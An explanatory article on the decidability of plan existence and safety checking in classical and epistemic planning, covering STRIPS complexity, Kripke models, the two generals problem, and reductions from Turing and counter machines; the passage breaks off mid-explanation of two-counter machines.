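# Can a program verify that a planning agent will never reach a forbidden state? Decidability limits in epistemic and plausibility planning

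## Planning tasks, knowledge and forbidden goals

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to compute sequences of actions that reach a goal. A planning program, or planner, takes a *planning task* as input, which consists of an initial state, a finite set of actions called the *action library*, and a formula that describes the goal. A plan is a finite sequence of actions from the library that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal formula is true.

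A safety check uses the same ingredients, but its goal is a *forbidden goal*, a formula describing the states that the planner must never reach. The checker must decide whether any sequence of actions makes this formula true. If none does, the library is *safe* from that initial state. The checker is solving the *plan existence problem*: given a planning task, decide whether some sequence of its actions reaches the goal. Any theorem about this problem applies whether the goal is one we want to reach or one we want to rule out.

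If actions change only plain facts, such as which door is open, a program can always determine whether the agent can reach a forbidden state, given enough time. No program can do this for every library of actions when the actions also change what several agents know about one another.

### Classical planning

Classical planning is the oldest and simplest form of planning. One agent acts, it sees everything relevant, each action has a single predictable outcome, and nothing happens between actions. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) uses a formal version named after STRIPS, an early planning language from the Stanford Research Institute. There is a finite list of facts, each true or false at any moment, and a state is the set of true facts. An action has preconditions (facts that must be true, or false, beforehand) and postconditions (facts that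 it makes true or false).

Bylander's example has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. Twelve facts describe them: nine of the form "this block is on that block" or "this block is on the table", and three of the form "nothing is on this block". Moving C from A to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards C is on the table, nothing is on A, and C is no longer on A. Eighteen such actions cover every possible move.

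With n facts there are 2^n sets of facts, so 10 facts give 1,024 states and the twelve facts about the blocks give 4,096. Most of these are physically impossible, such as every block being on every other block. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, and starting from any of them, the eighteen actions can reach only the other twelve. A checker can therefore list all 13, confirm that none has A on B and B on A, and certify the library as safe with respect to that forbidden goal.

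The method works for any classical task. It starts from the initial state, applies every applicable action, records each new state, and repeats this from the new states until no more appear. Since there are finitely many states, the procedure stops. The plan existence problem for classical planning is therefore *decidable*, meaning that a single algorithm always halts with the right answer. If a plan exists, there is also one with fewer than 2^n steps, because any loop that returns to an earlier state can be removed.

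Large tasks have too many states to list. A hundred facts give about 1.3 × 10^30 states, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need some 40 trillion years. Bylander describes an algorithm that is even slower than listing the states but needs very little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S to state T, the algorithm tries every state M as a possible halfway point and calls itself twice, once to check whether S can reach M in half the steps and once to check whether M can reach T in the other half. The second call can reuse the memory of the first. With 100 facts the calls nest about 100 deep, and each level has to hold only a few states of 100 bits each, so the whole computation fits into roughly five kilobytes.

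Such problems form the class PSPACE, the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer using memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the question (like n² or n³, as opposed to 2^n). Bylander proved that classical plan existence is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into it. A fast algorithm for classical planning would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) showed that any computation taking t steps on a standard model of a computer can be done in memory of order √(t log t), and described one consequence as "a little progress" towards separating PSPACE from P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms.

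The proof of completeness encodes a Turing machine as an action library, a technique used throughout the theory of planning. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol under the head and, depending on that symbol and its internal state, writes a new symbol, moves the head one square and changes its internal state. Bylander used one fact for each combination of symbol and square ("symbol x is in square i") and one for each combination of square and internal state ("the head is at square i in internal state q"). Each transition of the machine becomes three actions. The first combines the head's position, the internal state and the symbol into a single fact, the second replaces the symbol, and the third moves the head. The goal is a fact that an action can make true only when the machine has halted and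 accepted its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts.

This translation needs separate facts for each square of the tape. A task with finitely many facts can therefore simulate only a machine with a fixed length of tape, which has finitely many configurations. Classical planning is decidable because of this limit. Before Bylander wrote, Chapman had proved plan existence undecidable for TWEAK, a more expressive planner without the limit. Erol and colleagues traced that result to an infinite supply of named objects.

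Planning can remain hard even when actions are simple. Bylander found that plan existence stays PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two postconditions. If actions can make facts true but never false, each useful step adds a fact, so a task with n facts has a plan of at most n steps or none at all. This puts the problem in NP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly (here, the plan itself). It is still among the hardest problems in NP, as is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, an example from complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. Bylander obtained polynomial-time algorithms only under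 tighter restrictions, such as limiting actions to a single postcondition and only positive preconditions.

Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, studied libraries in which each action has only one precondition and one effect. Even then, the planning problem is NP-hard, and whether it lies in NP is unknown. Using a program that solves logical puzzles, they proved that the longest plan ever needed has 29 actions with 5 facts and 39 with 6, compared with general upper limits of 31 and 63. These results concern how much computation the check takes. The check always ends if the library's actions involve only a finite list of facts.

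### Worlds that an agent cannot rule out

Many goals are about what somebody knows. In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) describe a parent who has to collect a birthday present from the post office. The parent wants to have the parcel, wants the husband to know this so that he does not make a wasted trip, and wants the daughter not to know. The last wish could also be stated as the forbidden goal "the daughter knows". Planning with such goals and actions is called epistemic planning, and DEL stands for dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how actions change knowledge.

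A planning problem with one uncertain agent is still finite. Planners represent the agent's uncertainty by a belief state, the set of all ordinary states that could be the true one given what the agent knows. Ten facts give 1,024 ordinary states and 2^1024 sets of them. That number has 309 digits, but it is finite, so plan existence remains decidable. A second agent adds knowledge about knowledge, such as whether agent a knows that agent b knows a fact, whether b knows that a knows that b knows it, and so on without end.

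Epistemic logic has formulas for all of these levels. They combine plain facts using "not" (written ¬), "and" (∧) and an operator K_a for each agent a, where K_a φ reads "agent a knows that φ". The *modal depth* of a formula is the deepest nesting of K operators in it. A plain fact has depth 0. Negation doesn't change the depth, a conjunction is as deep as its deeper part, and K_a φ is one deeper than φ. For example, K_a p has depth 1, and K_a K_b p ("a knows that b knows that p") has depth 2. K_a p ∧ K_b p has depth 1, because neither K operator is inside the other.

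These formulas are true or false in an *epistemic state*, which logicians also call a pointed Kripke model. It consists of

- a finite, non-empty set W of possible worlds, one of them marked as the actual world;
- for each agent a, a set of links between worlds, where a link from w to v means that if w were the actual world, a would consider v possible;
- for each world, the list of facts true there.

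A plain fact is true at a world if it is on that world's list, and "not" and "and" work as usual. K_a φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that a's links reach from w. This means that an agent knows something when it holds in every world the agent cannot rule out. A formula is true in the epistemic state if it is true at the actual world.

The links are usually meant to behave like indistinguishability, so each world has a link to itself, links run in both directions, and two links in a row imply a direct one. Such links form an equivalence relation, and the resulting logic is *S5*, the standard logic of knowledge. Achilleos (2026) sets out in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* how each property of the links makes a principle about knowledge valid. Because every world has a link to itself, whatever an agent knows is true. Because two links in a row imply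 a direct one, agents know what they know. In an equivalence relation, any two worlds that an agent considers possible are also linked to each other, so agents know what they do not know.

S5 cannot represent false beliefs because it requires every world to be linked to itself for each agent. If agent a believes φ when φ is false, the actual world is not among the worlds a considers possible, so a has no link from that world to itself. Planning with mistaken agents needs weaker conditions on the links, or models that also rank the worlds by how plausible each agent finds them.

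### The two generals

The coordinated attack problem, which Gray described in 1978 and which has since become a classic of distributed computing, makes a good test case. Two generals, a and b, camp on either side of an enemy and win only if they attack at the same time. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on any trip. Bolander and colleagues wrote a version of the story as a planning task with just three facts:

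- d: general a has decided to attack at dawn;
- m_a: the messenger is with general a;
- m_b: the messenger is with general b.

If m_a and m_b are both false, the enemy has the messenger.

The initial state, s0, has two worlds. In the actual world, w1, both d and m_a are true. In w2, only m_a is true. General a knows his own decision, so he can tell the two worlds apart, but general b cannot. Therefore b has links between w1 and w2, and all other links run from a world to itself. In s0, the formula d is true but K_b d is false, because b considers w2 possible.

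An *epistemic action* has the same structure as an epistemic state, with events in place of worlds. It is a finite set of possible events, one of which is marked as the event that actually happens. For each agent, links connect the events that the agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true at a world for the event to occur there. An event may also have postconditions, each of which assigns a formula to a fact. After the event, the fact has the truth value that the formula had before. An event without postconditions changes no facts, but it may change what agents know.

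Sending the messenger from a to b is an action with two events. The messenger arrives in e1, the marked event, and the enemy captures him in e2. Event e1 has the precondition d ∧ m_a, and its postconditions make m_a false and m_b true. Event e2 can happen in any world and makes both m_a and m_b false. General a sees only the messenger's departure and so cannot tell e1 from e2, but b can. A second action sends the messenger from b to a, with the roles of a and b swapped.

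An action is *applicable* in a state when the precondition of its marked event is true in the actual world. The *product update* then computes the next state by pairing worlds with events:

- The new worlds are all pairs (w, e) such that the precondition of e is true at w.
- Agent a has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when a has a link from w to v and a link from e to f.
- A fact is true at (w, e) exactly when the formula that e assigns to it was true at w. If e assigns nothing, the fact keeps its old value.
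- The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the marked event.

Under the rule for links, an agent confuses two outcomes only if it could confuse the two earlier situations and also the two events that took place.

General a now sends the first message. Two worlds and two events make four pairs, but only three become worlds in the new state, s1, because e1 requires d, which is false at w2. In (w1, e1), the actual world, d and m_b are true. In (w1, e2) only d is true, and in (w2, e2) nothing is. General a has links between the first two, since a cannot tell delivery from capture. General b has links between the last two, since b could not tell w1 from w2 and learns nothing new if the messenger is captured. Neither general has a link between the first and third, because only b confused the worlds and only a confuses the events. The three worlds therefore form a chain. At the actual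 world, b's only link is back to that world, so b now knows d. But a considers the second world possible, and there b does not know d. Hence K_b d is true, but K_a K_b d is false because a cannot be sure that the message arrived.

So b sends the messenger back. Successful delivery requires d and m_b, which hold only in the first of the three worlds, so it gives one pair. Capture can happen in any of the three and gives three more, so the result is a chain of four worlds. This time b cannot tell delivery from capture, so b has the link between the actual world and the second one. General a now knows that b knows d, but b does not know that a knows this. A third message, from a to b, repeats the pattern, with one pair for delivery and four for capture, making five worlds.

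| State | Chain of worlds, actual world first, with the agent whose link joins each pair | Worlds | Now true | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | {d, m_a} –b– {m_a} | 2 | d | K_b d |
| s1 | {d, m_b} –a– {d} –b– { } | 3 | K_b d | K_a K_b d |
| s2 | {d, m_a} –b– {d} –a– {d} –b– { } | 4 | K_a K_b d | K_b K_a K_b d |
| s3 | {d, m_b} –a– {d} –b– {d} –a– {d} –b– { } | 5 | K_b K_a K_b d | K_a K_b K_a K_b d |

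Each message makes the chain one world longer. The capture event has no requirements, so each update keeps a complete copy of the previous chain, and the delivery event adds one world at the front. After n messages the chain has n + 2 worlds. Exactly one of the two actions is applicable in each state, because the messenger is always with one general or the other. The state space is therefore a single infinite line, whereas three facts would give a classical planner only eight states.

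Some of this growth can be redundant, because product updates can create useless copies of worlds. Consider an action with two events that have no requirements or effects and that no agent can tell apart, such as a coin landing heads or tails in a sealed box when the result affects nothing. Each use of the action doubles the number of worlds without changing which formulas are true. Logicians use the notion of *bisimilar* states to set such copies aside. Two epistemic states are bisimilar if their worlds can be paired so that the two actual worlds form a pair, paired worlds have the same facts, and whenever an agent has a link from one world in a pair to a world *w*, the same agent has a link from the other world in the pair to a world paired with *w*. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas, and applying the same epistemic action to them produces bisimilar states, as Achilleos notes.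 A planner may therefore replace each state with its smallest bisimilar version without affecting which goals it can reach.

This shrinks the sealed coin's state space back to a single state, but it does not shrink the generals' chains. In the state after n messages, every statement "x knows that y knows that ... d" with up to n operators is true, because a path of n links from the actual world is too short to reach the far end of the chain, where d is false. One such statement with n + 1 operators is false. So for any two different numbers of messages, some formula is true after one and false after the other, and no two states on the line are bisimilar.

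A fact is common knowledge when it is true in every world reachable from the actual world by any chain of links, whichever agents the links belong to. The last world of the chain, where d is false, remains after every update, so d never becomes common knowledge and the generals never attack. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, proved more generally that no protocol can attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. Bolander (2019), in the lecture slides *Epistemic Planning*, describes this as a planning task that has no solution if the goal is "d is common knowledge", but has a solution of length n if the goal is "everybody knows that everybody knows that ... d", n levels deep.

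### Forbidden facts and forbidden knowledge

In this example, a forbidden goal can be of two kinds. The first concerns only facts, so whether a plan reaches it depends on the actual world and not on what the generals believe. One such goal is ¬m_a ∧ ¬m_b, "the enemy has the messenger". For this goal, the library is safe from s0 because delivery is the marked event in both actions, so in the actual world the messenger only ever moves between the generals. It is safe even though, after the first message, general a considers it quite possible that the enemy has the messenger. The result depends on which event the modeller marks. If the library also had a third action, identical to the first except that capture is the marked event, a plan of length one would reach the forbidden goal.

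The other kind of forbidden goal concerns knowledge. Suppose that general a's decision is a secret and b must not learn it. The forbidden goal is then K_b d, a formula of depth 1. It is false in s0 and true in s1, so a single action, sending the messenger, makes it true. In both s0 and s2, the facts in the actual world are d (the decision stands) and m_a (the messenger is at home), but in s2 general b knows the secret. A checker that stored only the facts would treat the two states as one and miss that the forbidden goal holds in s2 but not in s0.

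A finite search is sometimes enough to check whether forbidden knowledge can be reached. Bolander and colleagues also treat a puzzle in which Anne has an even number, Bill has an odd number, both numbers lie between 0 and N, and both players know that they differ by one. The only actions are to announce truthfully "I know your number" or "I don't know your number". Each announcement is an epistemic action with a single event and no postconditions, so it can remove worlds but not add any. If N = 6, Anne holds 2 and Bill holds 1, there are six possible worlds at first. Anne announces that she does not know Bill's number, which rules out the worlds where she holds 0 or 6, because in those worlds she would know it. Four worlds remain. Bill then announces that he knows Anne's number, which leaves two worlds, and in the actual one both players know both numbers. With N = 2 and the same numbers,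 Bill cannot tell whether Anne holds 0 or 2, and no announcement they can truthfully make changes the state. If "each knows the other's number" is the forbidden goal, the library is unsafe for N = 6 and safe for N = 2, and a checker can establish both results by examining a handful of states.

### Halting, searching and reductions

When the state space is infinite, an exhaustive search may never end. A checker can still explore the states in order of distance from the start, first those one action away, then those two away, and so on. If a plan reaches the goal, this search finds it after finitely many steps. If no plan does, the search may go on for ever. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, point out that finding plans is therefore always at least *semi-decidable*, meaning that some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run for ever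 on a "no". In the generals example, the search finds the plan for K_b d at its first step. A search for a lost messenger would continue along the chain for ever, even though a two-line argument shows that it will never find one.

A class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no single algorithm always halts with the right answer to every question in the class. The term does not apply to a single question. Each planning task either has a solution or has none, and for many tasks somebody can prove which. A class can be decidable even if it includes tasks with infinite state spaces. Bolander and colleagues report that an algorithm can decide the class of all tasks whose actions have preconditions and postconditions of modal depth 0, which includes the generals' task.

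The standard undecidable problem is the *halting problem*: given a program and an input, decide whether the program ever stops. It is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and wait for it to stop. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. Run on its own text, D would stop if H's answer was "runs for ever" and run for ever if H's answer was "stops". H would be wrong either way, so no such H exists. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, even if the machine starts on a blank tape (Fortnow, *AI and Intro Theory*, Computational Complexity, 2025).

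One way to prove a problem undecidable is by *reduction* from a problem already known to be undecidable. A reduction from problem B to problem C is a computable translation that turns each question of B into a question of C with the same answer. An algorithm for C could then be used to answer every question of B, so if B is undecidable, C is too. To show in this way that planning is undecidable, one has to translate programs into planning tasks. Translating planning tasks into questions about halting would show only that planning is no harder than the halting problem.

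Bolander describes how to translate a machine into a planning task. The initial epistemic state encodes the machine's starting configuration, the epistemic actions encode its instructions, and the goal formula is true exactly in states that represent a halted machine. The classical version of this translation could represent only a limited tape, because every square needed its own facts. Epistemic states can grow without any new facts, as the generals' chain does with each message, and a chain of worlds can hold as much data as a computation needs. If the translation succeeds for every machine, then the machine halts exactly when the planning task has a solution. If that goal is the forbidden one, the library is safe exactly when the machine runs for ever, so a checker that could always determine whether a library is safe would solve the halting problem.

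## Why proving a goal unreachable is harder than reaching it

### What the checker has to answer

A checker receives a planning task with a forbidden goal and has to halt with the correct answer, "safe" or "unsafe". It can fail by raising a false alarm, missing a violation, or running forever without answering. Avoiding any one of these failures is easy. For example, a program that always answers "unsafe" never misses a violation, and a program that never answers gives no wrong answers. Avoiding all three on every task is hard.

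In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, Aucher and Bolander require every action in a plan to be applicable when it is executed, but they test the goal only in the last state. A safety check must also test every intermediate state. Suppose the forbidden goal for the two generals is "b knows of the attack, but a does not know that b knows", or K_b d ∧ ¬K_a K_b d. This is true in s1, after the first message, and false in s2, after b's reply, so the plan with both messages passes through a forbidden state even though it ends in a permitted one.

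The checker still catches this violation, because sending only the first message is also a plan, and it ends in s1. An executable plan stays executable when cut short, so if a plan passes through a forbidden state, the part up to that state solves the planning task. If the forbidden goal is true at the start, the empty sequence solves it. A library is therefore safe from a given start exactly when the planning task with the forbidden goal has no solution, so a checker that is always right also decides whether a plan exists, with "yes" and "no" swapped.

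### Searching for violations and searching for safety

If a library is unsafe, a program that tests longer and longer action sequences will eventually find a violation. Each test takes a finite time, because epistemic states have finitely many worlds and actions have finitely many events. Anyone can then confirm the violation by replaying the sequence.

Suppose there were also a program C that eventually halts with the answer "safe" on every safe library and never gives that answer on an unsafe one. A checker could then alternate between one step of the search for violations and one step of C. Every library is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two programs would eventually give an answer, and that answer would be correct. The combined program would therefore decide plan existence. But Aucher and Bolander proved that no algorithm decides plan existence for epistemic planning, even with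 two agents, S5 links and actions that change no facts. So C cannot exist, which means that safety, unlike unsafety, is not semi-decidable.

The argument still allows proofs that a particular library is safe, such as the short one about the generals' messenger. It rules out a single method that would eventually succeed for every safe library. It also rules out a certificate format that covers every safe library, where a certificate is a file that a program can check in finite time and that no unsafe library can have. If such a format existed, Program C could try all possible files until one passed, which would be a method that succeeds for every safe library.

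*Undecidable problems* (Poonen 2012) describes another problem for which mathematicians once hoped to find such a second search. The problem is whether copies of a given finite set of Wang tiles, which are square tiles with coloured edges, can cover the infinite plane so that touching edges match. If they cannot, there is some finite square they cannot cover, and a search through larger and larger squares will find it. Hao Wang conjectured that any set that can cover the plane can do so in a repeating pattern, which a second search would find. Alternating between the two searches would then settle every case. But in 1966 Robert Berger proved that the tiling problem is undecidable. Some sets therefore cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern, and for those sets both searches run for ever.

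### Why no depth limit is enough

A checker could instead search to a fixed depth and answer "safe" if it has found no forbidden state. For a classical task with n facts, this works with a limit of 2^n actions. It also works for a single agent with S5 links when actions change no facts. Achilleos observes that a plan in this case never needs more actions than the initial state has worlds, because each useful action only rules out worlds.

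In an undecidable class of tasks, no computable limit on the length of the shortest violation works. The size s of a task is the number of symbols needed to write it down. Suppose that, for some computable function f, every unsafe task of size s had a violation of at most f(s) actions. A checker could compute f(s), test the finitely many action sequences up to that length, and answer "safe" if none reached the forbidden goal. It would always halt with the right answer, so the class would be decidable. Therefore, for every computable f, some unsafe task has a shortest violation longer than f(s). There are infinitely many such tasks, because if there were only finitely many, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable limit that covered them all.

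A checker that searches to depth 2^s, or to depth 2^(2^s), will still declare some unsafe libraries safe. The same argument applies to any limit that a program can compute in advance, including one based on other features of the task.

*The Local Structure of Bounded Degree Graphs* (2020) gives the same argument for Post's correspondence problem, a standard undecidable problem about tiles. Each tile has one string of symbols on top and another below, and each kind of tile can be used any number of times. The problem is to decide whether there is a match, which is a row of tiles whose top strings, read together, spell the same thing as the bottom strings.

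Small sets of tiles can have very long shortest matches. Zhao's *List of hard PCP instances* (2001) includes a set of three tiles: 1101 over 1, 0110 over 11, and 1 over 110. Its shortest match uses 252 tiles. The top and bottom rows must contain the same number of 0s and the same number of 1s, so the three tiles must appear in the ratio 2:1:4. The match therefore uses 72, 36 and 144 copies of them, respectively, and each row is 576 symbols long.

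Achilleos translates such puzzles into action libraries. In the simplest version, with one agent and no conditions on the links, the library has one action for laying each kind of tile, one for ending the laying, and two for removing matching 0s or matching 1s from the ends of the two rows. Zhao's three tiles give six actions. The shortest plan has 829 actions, of which 252 lay tiles, one ends the laying and 576 remove symbols. If this task's goal is the forbidden state, a checker that stops at depth 800 wrongly reports the library as safe.

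For each task size s, some search depth is enough to find a violation in any task that has one. Only finitely many tasks have size s, so we can take the shortest violation in each and use the length of the longest one. But no program can compute this depth for every s. The busy beaver function S(n) is the counterpart for Turing machines. It is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before halting. A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, because such a machine never halts if it runs for more than S(n) steps.

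Individual values can still be proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proves that S(5) = 47,176,870, and the program Coq has checked the proof, which decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Turing machines deciders, part I* that the collaboration took two years and that its members wrote many specialised programs, each of which recognises one kind of endless behaviour. The result gives a correct depth limit for five-state machines but not for six-state machines. The same growth occurs in planning, because if a library simulates a machine with at least one action per step, the library's shortest violation is at least as long as the machine's entire run.

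### Classes, single cases, proofs and running time

Undecidability is easy to confuse with the claims that a particular library has no answer, that nobody can prove the answer, or that finding it takes too long.

The claim about a particular library is false, since every library is either safe or unsafe from a given start. Poonen points out that any single yes-or-no question has an algorithm that answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which one. Here, either the program that prints "safe" or the one that prints "unsafe" is right. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) extends this to any finite number of questions. For ν questions there are 2^ν possible tables of answers, one of which is correct, and a program that looks up answers in that table decides the class. The class of all planning tasks that fit into one megabyte is therefore decidable, although nobody could write down the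 table.

People can make progress on finite classes case by case. In *Further Tackling Post Correspondence Problem and Proof Generation*, Omori and Minamide (2025) settled all but three of the puzzles with three tiles and strings of at most four symbols, the family that includes Zhao's example. For the puzzles without a match, they looked for a property that holds at the start, survives every move and rules out a match, and produced proofs that the proof checker Isabelle/HOL can verify.

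A statement is unprovable only relative to a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof. Take any system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), whose axioms a program can list, and which is strong enough to replay plans. If the system proved that an unsafe library was safe, it could also prove the opposite by replaying the violating plan, so it would be inconsistent. Any library it proves safe is therefore safe. If it could prove the safety of every safe library, a program that listed all its proofs would be the impossible program C. So some safe libraries have no proof of safety in the system. Poonen notes that there must be infinitely many unprovable cases, since a program could store a finite number of exceptions.

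*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) uses a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts only if it finds one. Translating this machine into an action library produces one that is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the library is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the library is safe. A stronger system that includes the consistency of ZFC as an axiom can prove it in a few lines.

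Unprovable cases can occur even in a decidable class. Shiraishi studied grids of quantum particles and asked whether, on grids of every size, some state minimises all the local energy terms at once. If each particle has a fixed number d of basic states, checking one sufficiently large grid settles the question, so the problem is decidable for each d. But no algorithm computes a sufficient grid size from d. For a certain d, a correct algorithm exists, but ZFC cannot prove of any specific size that it is sufficient or that the algorithm using it is correct.

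A decidable problem such as classical planning can take impractically long to solve, while many cases of an undecidable problem are easy. Zhao's list gives a solving time of 35 seconds for the three-tile puzzle on a computer of that period, although there are about 10^120 ways to lay 252 tiles of three kinds in a row. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) describes a simpler method for Post's problem. It returns "no match" if on every tile neither string is the beginning of the other, and otherwise it runs forever. Its answer is always correct, because the first tile of any match must have one string that begins the other. By the report's counting argument, for 20 random tiles with binary strings of up to 20 symbols, the method fails to return an answer in fewer than one case in 2,000. Engineers do not write action libraries at random, however, so this result is little guide to how often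 a checker would succeed on theirs.

### What the library allows and what a planner does

If a library is safe from a given start, no planner that uses only its actions can reach the forbidden goal from there. But even if a particular planner never reaches the goal, the library may still be unsafe, because the planner may stop searching early, ignore some actions or prefer other plans.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes an algorithm that finds a plan whenever one exists and otherwise never stops. It runs a planner with a bound b on reasoning depth, which keeps only as much of each epistemic state as it needs to evaluate formulas of modal depth up to b. Each action whose conditions mention knowledge can use up some of this depth. When too little remains to evaluate the goal reliably, the planner abandons that branch. When no branches remain,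 the planner reports failure, and the algorithm raises b by one and starts again.

Anne and Bill's number puzzle with N = 6 shows the difference. Two announcements reach the forbidden goal "each knows the other's number". The goal and the condition of each announcement all have depth 1. With b = 1, the planner reports failure before making any announcement, because nothing would be left for evaluating the goal. With b = 2, it can consider only one announcement, which is not enough, so it reports failure again. With b = 3, it finds the plan. The library is the same in all three cases, so taking the first two failures as proof of safety would mean certifying an unsafe library.

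A checker could also try to determine whether the planner itself will ever choose a violating plan. For arbitrary programs this is undecidable too. A planner could run some other program to its end and only then carry out a violating plan, so predicting its choice would require predicting whether the other program halts. The question becomes decidable if the planner can carry out at most 100 actions before it shuts down for good. The checker can then test every sequence of up to 100 actions. If none reaches the forbidden goal, the planner cannot reach it. If some do, the checker can run the planner to see whether it chooses one of them, provided that the planner always finishes its computation and its choices depend only on the task.

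## Turing machines and counter machines written as action libraries

Proofs from 2011, 2013 and 2016 translate machines into epistemic planning tasks in the same way. An epistemic state encodes the machine's configuration, which is everything that determines what it does next, including the contents of its memory. Each instruction becomes one or more actions, and the forbidden goal is true in the states that encode a halted machine. Later proofs use the same approach but start from other undecidable problems, such as problems about cellular automata in Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber's *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (2018) or the tile puzzles that Achilleos uses.

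The translation has to meet two conditions. First, applying the action for the current instruction must turn a state that encodes one configuration into a state that encodes the next. Second, no other action may help the planner reach the goal. The second condition is needed because a planner may choose any applicable action, not just the one for the current instruction, and a checker has to consider every sequence. If a planner could skip straight to the halting instruction, the forbidden goal would be reachable even for a machine that runs forever. An out-of-turn action must therefore be inapplicable, do nothing, or lead to a state from which the goal can never be reached. If both conditions hold, some sequence of actions reaches the goal exactly when the machine halts.

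### A tape made of worlds

Bolander and Andersen encoded Turing machines using three agents, S5 links and actions that change facts. Their epistemic state has one world for each square of tape in use. At each world, a fact is true that represents the symbol in the square. Two more facts are true at the world for the square under the head, one for the machine's internal state and one as a direction marker.

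Only the links can put the squares in order. One agent's links are not enough, because an equivalence relation links every world in a connected group to every other, which would leave the squares unordered. Bolander and Andersen therefore alternate two agents, i and j. Agent i cannot tell square 1 from square 2, j cannot tell 2 from 3, i cannot tell 3 from 4, and so on, as in the generals' chain. Each square then has at most one neighbour through i and at most one through j. The direction marker at the head's square shows which neighbour is on the right. If r_i is true there, it is the neighbour through i, and if r_j is true, it is the neighbour through j.

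Suppose the machine has an instruction to write y, switch to internal state q′ and move right when it reads symbol x in internal state q. The action for this instruction has four events, which work as follows in the version for marker r_i.

| Event | Where it can occur | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Squares where i knows that the head is elsewhere | Nothing |
| e2 | The head's square | Replaces x with y and removes q and r_i |
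| e3 | The right neighbour, where the head is absent but i considers it possible that it is there | Adds q′ and r_j |
| e4 | The head's square, if i knows that the head is there | Makes a blank square with q′ and r_j |

Event e4 extends the tape. Agent i knows that the head is at its square only if that square has no right neighbour, because otherwise i would confuse the two squares. A machine starting on a blank tape has a single world, where q0, "blank" and r_i are true. If its first instruction is to write 1, move right and enter q1, both e2 and e4 can occur at this world, so the product update makes two copies of it. In one copy the symbol 1 is true, and the other is a blank square with the head in state q1. An i-link connects the copies because the original world had an i-link to itself and i cannot tell e2 from e4. The tape is now one square longer, with no new facts in the language.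 The new head position has the marker r_j, so the next instruction needs a version of the action with i and j swapped. The library contains both versions of every instruction.

An action taken out of turn here is either inapplicable or leaves the tape unchanged. Bolander and Andersen allow a state to have several marked worlds, and an action is applicable only if each marked world has an event that can occur there. An action for the wrong symbol or the wrong marker has no event that fits the head's square, so it is inapplicable. An action for the wrong internal state fits every square through e1, and the update returns the same tape.

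The goal is for the halting state q_f to be true somewhere on the tape. The head can be any distance from where it started, so no formula that covers only a fixed number of links can express this with i and j alone. One solution is to use common knowledge, since the machine has halted if it is not common knowledge that q_f is false. Bolander and Andersen also give a solution without common knowledge, which adds a third agent, k, who cannot tell any of the squares apart. The goal is then ¬K_k ¬q_f, "k considers it possible that the machine has halted", which has depth 1.

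Bolander and Andersen did not think undecidability ruled out practical planning, because a planner inside a larger system would stop searching after a reasonable time anyway. But a safety check that stops early leaves open whether the agent can reach a forbidden state.

Their proof left open whether two agents would be enough without common knowledge. It also left open whether the undecidability came from changes to the world, since every step of the simulation overwrites facts. If so, it would disappear if agents could only exchange information.

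### Numbers stored in the links

Aucher and Bolander answered both questions in 2013. Their construction needs only two agents with S5 links, and its actions have no postconditions. Such actions can only copy worlds, delete them and remove links between them, and each copy keeps the facts of its original. The machine's memory must therefore be stored in the number and arrangement of the worlds.

For this purpose a Turing machine is awkward, because it rewrites symbols. Aucher and Bolander used *two-counter machines* instead. Such a machine has a program with numbered lines and two counters, each holding a whole number that is zero or more. There are four kinds of instruction:

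- add one to a counter and continue with the next line;
- jump to a given line;
- if a counter is zero, jump to a given line, and otherwise subtract one from it and continue with the next line;
- halt.

A configuration of a two-counter machine consists of three numbers, the current line and the values of the two counters. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that the halting problem for these machines is undecidable, because they can simulate any Turing machine. Two numbers encode the Turing machine's tape, one with the symbols to the left of the head as its digits and the other with those to the right. Moving the head means multiplying one number by a constant and dividing the other, which a machine with a few counters can do by repeated addition and subtraction. Two counters can replace several, because one counter can store a, b and c together as the number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. To add one to b, the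 machine multiplies this number by three, using the other counter for intermediate values.

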